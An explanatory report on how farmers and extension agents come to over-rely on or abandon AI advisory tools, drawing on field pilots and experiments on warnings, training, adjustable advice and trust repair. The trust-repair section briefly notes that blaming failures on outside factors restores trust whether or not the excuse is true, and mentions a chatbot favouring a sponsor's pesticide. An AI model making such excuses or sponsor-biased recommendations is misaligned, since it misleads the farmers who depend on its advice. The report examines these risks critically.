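Advisers have good reason to want a convenient tool, since even a very accurate one is useless if nobody has time to enter the data. But if a quicker tool makes more errors, they harm the farmer rather than the adviser who saves time. If the tool saves an adviser an hour per farm and gives each farmer one more wrong recommendation every few years, the adviser may never notice the extra errors, particularly if they reduce the harvest by only a few percent.

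The crop advisers also wanted to be able to edit recommendations and check them in the field, which would help them filter and adapt advice. But the experiment measured only which tools they would choose, so it cannot show whether their edits would improve the advice. It also doesn't establish the university's headline claim that advisers trust their gut over algorithms, because an adviser who picks a less accurate tool that needs less typing is still choosing an algorithm.

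In Opportunity International's pilot of the Ulangizi chatbot, about 150 support agents and government extension agents tried it from February to April 2024. Of these users, 95% rated its answers accurate, including 45% who rated them very accurate. Government agents, who had more expertise, rated its accuracy lower than support agents did. This resembles the insect-label experiment, in which people trained in entomology lost trust in a system whose errors novices overlooked. The government agents may also have rated the chatbot lower because it answered questions people used to bring to them. Nobody had independently graded the answers, so it is unclear which group's ratings were more accurate. If the government agents' ratings were, farmers were getting the chatbot's advice from support agents, who were less likely to notice its mistakes.

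### When one agent gives up for a whole village

About half of the people trained in the Ulangizi pilot were still using the tool after one month, and 30% after three. Errors may not explain the decline, since 65% of the suggestions for improvement concerned the voice feature. Poor connections also make the tool harder to use. Patrick Napanja, a support agent in southern Malawi, told Gondwe that waiting for replies could take up most of an hour-long village meeting.

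When an agent stops using a chatbot, farmers without smartphones lose it too. If 105 of 150 agents gave it up and each served 150 farmers, more than 15,000 people would lose access, most of whom might never have received a wrong answer. Daniel Mvalo, a Malawian technology specialist, warned in Gondwe's report that many farmers may never try AI again "if it fails even once." The Karnataka coffee growers were more forgiving, but they kept receiving forecast calls whether or not they answered. A farmer who depends on an agent's phone can try the chatbot again only if the agent does.

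In the Beta model, if 150 farmers each try a tool that is right 80% of the time, about 8% of them, or 12 people, eventually give it up. If a single agent decides for all 150 after watching the tool's answers one by one, there is an 8% chance that the whole village loses it. The average loss is the same, but the 12 farmers who quit individually have 138 neighbours whose good results could persuade them to try it again, while in a village whose agent gave up, nobody has new results to share.

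An agent can largely avoid this mistake by waiting for the season's pooled results, which are about as informative as ten independent outcomes. Starting from a Beta(3, 1) prior, she would give up on the tool only if at most four of the ten were successes. If the tool is right 80% of the time, the chance of this is less than 1%. But if it is right only half the time, 62% of agents would still be recommending it when the next season began.

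## Ways to introduce a tool so that reliance matches its accuracy

Whoever introduces an advisory tool has some control over how farmers' first weeks with it go. Early errors can drive people away from the tool, but a smooth start can make them careless. In the house-search experiment, people who had a bad first session accepted far fewer wrong suggestions but also asked for fewer suggestions. A good introduction would make farmers similarly cautious without discouraging them from asking for advice.

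### Easy questions first

A developer can avoid many early failures by starting operators on questions that the tool answers well and whose results they can see quickly. The maize farmer might spend a month using her app to forecast the next day's rain before she uses it to decide when to plant. In the Beta model, early successes keep her from quitting after later failures.

Those successes are weak evidence of how the tool will do on harder questions. Suppose a chatbot names common pests correctly 95% of the time but gives sound advice on spray mixtures only 60% of the time. A farmer who starts at Beta(3, 1) and asks 20 questions about pests will typically get 19 good answers and one bad one, which raises her estimate to 22/24, or 92%. If she carries that estimate over to spray mixtures, she will need to ask about 128 questions on mixtures before it falls to 65%, even if she recognises every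 bad answer. Wu came to trust his chatbot in much this way before he asked it for a spraying plan. An agent can reduce the risk by telling farmers when they are moving on to a harder kind of question and how much worse the tool does on it.

### Saying how often the tool is wrong

A tool that is right 80% of the time has a 67% chance of making at least one mistake in its first five pieces of advice. A farmer who knows this is less likely to take the first mistake as proof that the tool is useless. If she gives the stated accuracy the weight of ten outcomes, she starts at Beta(8, 2), and two initial failures lower her estimate to 67% instead of 50%. But an inflated figure, like an agent's endorsement, would keep her using a bad tool for longer, so the stated accuracy should come from tests on her own crop and region.

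The wording used to describe a tool's accuracy may also affect reliance. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 people classify images of invented tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. They told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third nothing. Emphasising errors did more than emphasising accuracy to stop people following wrong advice. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone. In another experiment in the paper, people given a general warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

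Warnings may also reduce reliance on good advice. Vicente and Matute cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song in which people who were told the AI's accuracy, in either wording, accepted fewer of its recommendations than people who were told nothing. A warning that makes farmers reject more advice, both good and bad, lowers over-reliance but raises under-reliance. It also has no effect if they don't see it, as Wu missed the small print above his chat.

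### Failures in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared hearing about failures with experiencing them. They trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that sounded an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. All the students heard that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they knew it had.

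In the main session, the aid worked properly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice in time. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training, where mistakes had no consequences.

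The students did not apply this lesson to the aid's diagnoses. When it finally gave a wrong one, 74% of them followed it, with little difference between the groups. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the readings they needed to prove it wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded. The later experiment had only 23 usable participants, so its percentages are rough, but the two results are consistent. A dairy worker who meets false alarms in training may learn to examine cows before treating them. She probably needs to see a sick cow that the sensors missed before she learns to watch the cows that are not on the list.

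Training has limits even when it covers the right kind of failure. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

Training that concentrates on errors can also leave people no better at judging advice. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Participants judged ten reviews, did eight further tasks, and then judged ten more. For three of the four groups, the eight tasks were a "debugging" exercise. They decided whether the AI's advice was correct, corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence, and then learned the right answers. The researchers hoped that this would teach people when to rely on the AI.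 Across the three groups, the results were:

| | Before the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 62% | 70% |
| Wrong advice followed | 36% | 39% |
| Correct final decisions | 67% | 63% |

The first two rows count only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. People rejected more good advice without getting better at resisting bad advice. The shift was clearest among those who met the wrong advice at the start of the exercise, whose rejection of right advice rose from 57% to 71%. But the differences between the groups, including a fourth that did the eight tasks as ordinary judgments, were not statistically significant. So the experiment shows that the exercise did not help, but not that it caused the decline.

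The design of the exercise may explain why it didn't help. He and his colleagues deliberately made half of its advice wrong, though the AI was otherwise wrong only a fifth of the time. Participants also underrated the AI to begin with, guessing it had been right on about 5.8 of the first ten reviews when it had been right on eight. People who already underrate a tool have little to gain from seeing more of its errors. A trainer could avoid both problems by showing errors at their real rate and teaching a way to catch each one, such as checking whether a weedkiller's label names the crop.

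### Advice that operators can adjust

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

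In a second experiment, with 816 people, the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. The model attracted 47% of those who could not alter its forecasts, 71% of those who could move them by 10 percentiles, and 68% of those who could move them by only 2. A third experiment tested whether this willingness lasted after people had seen the model's errors. Most still chose to use the model in some form for a second round, with these average errors:

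| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

People chose their own method, so the rows may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. However, the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes did better. Dietvorst and colleagues note that wider limits may be better when people have information the algorithm lacks, as farmers often do about their own fields.

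Small adjustments suit advice about quantities and dates, such as how much fertilizer to spread or when to irrigate. They don't help when the advice recommends the wrong action altogether. Wu would probably still have lost his sesame if he had cut the dose of fomesafen by a tenth. Being able to adjust the advice could also draw people to a poor tool. Letting participants move a forecast by 2 percentiles could do little to reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles, but it raised use of the model by 21 percentage points. This helped participants only because the model forecast more accurately than they did. User control also removed the significant effect of error timing in the experiments by Kim, Yang and Zhang, which would be just as unhelpful with a tool that people should stop using.

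### Advice that changes with the operator's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason showed that doctors accept more wrong diagnoses when their trust is high, and they also tested a remedy. Doctors made diagnoses and other participants answered science questions, both with help from a simulated adviser. After learning each right answer, they rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the adviser added a short argument for its next recommendation. If it was above 8, the adviser added one or two reasons the recommendation might be wrong.

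At low trust, the supporting arguments cut under-reliance by 13–31%, depending on the task. At high trust, the counter-arguments cut over-reliance by 10–23%. The sum of the two error rates also fell, by up to 38%, so people did not simply exchange one mistake for the other. Their decisions improved by 8–20%. Srinivasan and Thomason then repeated the test on science questions with a real but small and now dated language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group:

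| | Ordinary advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice followed, when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Correct final decisions, when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

The effect of an intervention depended on its timing. Showing supporting arguments with every recommendation lowered the doctors' accuracy. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low.

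This method would be hard to use in a farm tool because it requires a measure of how much each operator trusts the tool. The researchers' best estimate of trust from each person's record of use had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's ratings, so the app would have to ask operators directly. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, which farmers rarely do. And high trust is not a mistake if the tool is accurate enough to justify it. A developer could start with decisions that are hard to undo. If a farmer who trusts a chatbot highly asks for a spraying plan, the answer could include the most likely reason the plan might be wrong. A line saying that fomesafen is not approved for every crop would have given Wu something to check.

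### A track record for people who have left

None of these measures reaches a farmer who deleted the app after two early failures and whose estimate of its accuracy is stuck at 50%. Suppose an agent tells her that 40 of the last 50 forecasts for her district were right. If she counts these forecasts like her own results, her estimate rises to 43/56, or 77%. If she is suspicious and gives each one a tenth of that weight, her estimate still rises to 7/11, or 64%, which is enough for her to try the app again.

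The closest field evidence comes from Tanzanian fertilizer markets, where farmers bought more urea after researchers told them it had tested well. An honest record of a tool's accuracy also helps current users leave a bad tool. Developers have a motive to publish only the months when the tool did well, so someone else should keep the record, include the times the tool failed to warn, and start a new record whenever the developer replaces the model.

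### Apologies, explanations and compensation

After a failure, a developer can try to win back trust directly. Trust often recovers without help, so a fair test needs a comparison group that receives no apology or explanation. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 22 such studies of robots, with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Connor Esterwood, one of the researchers, called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful."

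Studies that only track people's ratings over time can make trust repair look more effective than it is. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a construction robot fell from 76.5 to 57.0 when it failed to deliver material, then rose to 65.6 after it apologised and displayed a sad face. The robot regained 44% of the lost trust, but some of that might have returned without the apology and sad face.

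Some responses to an error are riskier than others. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their effect as failures accumulated, and in which a broken promise lowered trust more sharply than simpler responses. A chatbot that is wrong one time in five should therefore not promise that an error won't happen again. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found in *Would You Trust Me Now?* that a robot that denied its mistake made people more uncomfortable than one that apologised or offered compensation. The reason for the failure matters too. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), explaining an error restored every aspect of a partner's perceived trustworthiness, but explaining a deliberate decision to take a risk restored only people's belief in its ability. A farmer may similarly forgive a chatbot more readily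 for misreading a photograph than for favouring a sponsor's pesticide.

An explanation that restores trust in a tool after an error can fail to improve reliance, or even make it worse. Studies of AI apologies most often evaluate whether trust recovers, according to the review *AI Apology* (2024). *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes research in which the most effective explanation blamed the failure on outside factors. Such an excuse could restore trust whether or not it was true, and a farmer who accepted it every time would never learn that the tool was poor. An explanation improves reliance only if it helps her recognise the next error, for example by telling her that the forecast is less accurate for farms on the hill. People do not always draw that kind of lesson. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, about 15% of comments on made-up answers mentioned using the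 AI differently in future, and 18% expressed a loss of trust.

Compensating a farmer for wrong advice reduces her losses, so it can keep her using a tool without changing her opinion of it. If the developer refunds $20 of the $55 that the maize farmer loses on each wrong forecast, the accuracy she needs to break even falls from 55% to 35/(45 + 35), or about 44%, and two early failures no longer make her quit. But she would also keep using a tool that is right only half the time, at the developer's expense, and would have less reason to check its advice. A refund that covers only the first season would limit both problems while she learns how accurate the tool is.

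### Two seasons with a pest-advice tool

Suppose a project offers 200 maize farmers a phone tool that analyses weekly photographs of their plants and recommends whether to spray against fall armyworm. Agronomists first test the tool on 100 local cases, and it is right on 80. Field agents tell the farmers that about one in five of its recommendations will be wrong. In training, each farmer works through ten of the test cases, including two the tool got wrong. In one it recommended a needless spray, and in the other it missed an infestation. The agent shows the farmer how to catch both errors by looking for caterpillars inside the plant.

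The first season lasts ten weeks, with 40 farmers starting each week for five weeks. Each follows the tool on a single trial plot, which limits what she can lose. She records her own plan before seeing the advice and her decision afterwards. She could learn little about the tool's accuracy from one harvest on one plot, so two scouts give feedback on whether the advice is right. Each scout inspects four fields a day, five days a week. They check every farmer's first piece of advice before she acts on it, then 200 later pieces chosen at random, and correct any errors on the spot. The random checks include farmers who have stopped using the tool, and the project counts them as rejecting the advice.

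For about 8 of the 40 farmers who start each week, the first advice they get will be wrong. An agent visits each of them within a few days, works out what went wrong, and shows them how they might have noticed the error. The project pays for any crop that wrong advice destroys on a trial plot.

By the end of the season, about 40 farmers will have had a bad first piece of advice and 160 a good one. If 136 of the 160 with a good start (85%) are still using the tool, but only 24 of the 40 with a bad start (60%) are, early failures are probably driving people away despite the visits. That 25-point gap would be about three standard errors, but a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. If the scouts find that the tool is right only half the time, the project should withdraw it, no matter how many farmers want to keep it.

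Before the second season, agents present the scouts' results at village meetings and invite farmers who left to try again. Farmers can now use the tool on all their land. They can also adjust, within limits, how much damage it takes to trigger a recommendation to spray, but not the product or the maximum dose. The scouts check another 400 pieces of advice, this time all at random. These invented figures show three ways the season could go:

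| | First season | Second: learning | Second: abandonment | Second: over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers still using the tool at the end | 160 of 200 | 165 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Right advice followed | 240 of 320 (75%) | 256 of 320 (80%) | 112 of 320 (35%) | 304 of 320 (95%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 48 of 80 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All advice followed | 72% | 72% | 34% | 94% |

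The project should track the gap between the second and third rows. It widens from 15 percentage points to 40 if farmers are learning which advice to doubt, and shrinks to 5 if they are giving up on the tool or accepting nearly everything. A usage log would not show the learning, because farmers follow 72% of the advice in both seasons. It would also make over-reliance look like the best result, because farmers who accept nearly everything follow the most advice.

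The 400 checks are barely enough to detect a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 40%. With 80 wrong pieces of advice in each season, that fall is about 2.6 standard errors, and somewhat less in practice because neighbouring fields share pests. With half as many checks, the project could not confidently distinguish the improvement from chance.

If the figures suggest that farmers are abandoning the tool, agents should ask those who left whether the advice was bad or whether they lacked the money or labour to follow it, since better training would not help farmers who lacked money or labour. If the figures suggest that farmers rely on the tool too much, the project could repeat the training with new cases in which the tool is wrong, and have the tool make farmers wait and read a reason to doubt its advice before it confirms a spray.
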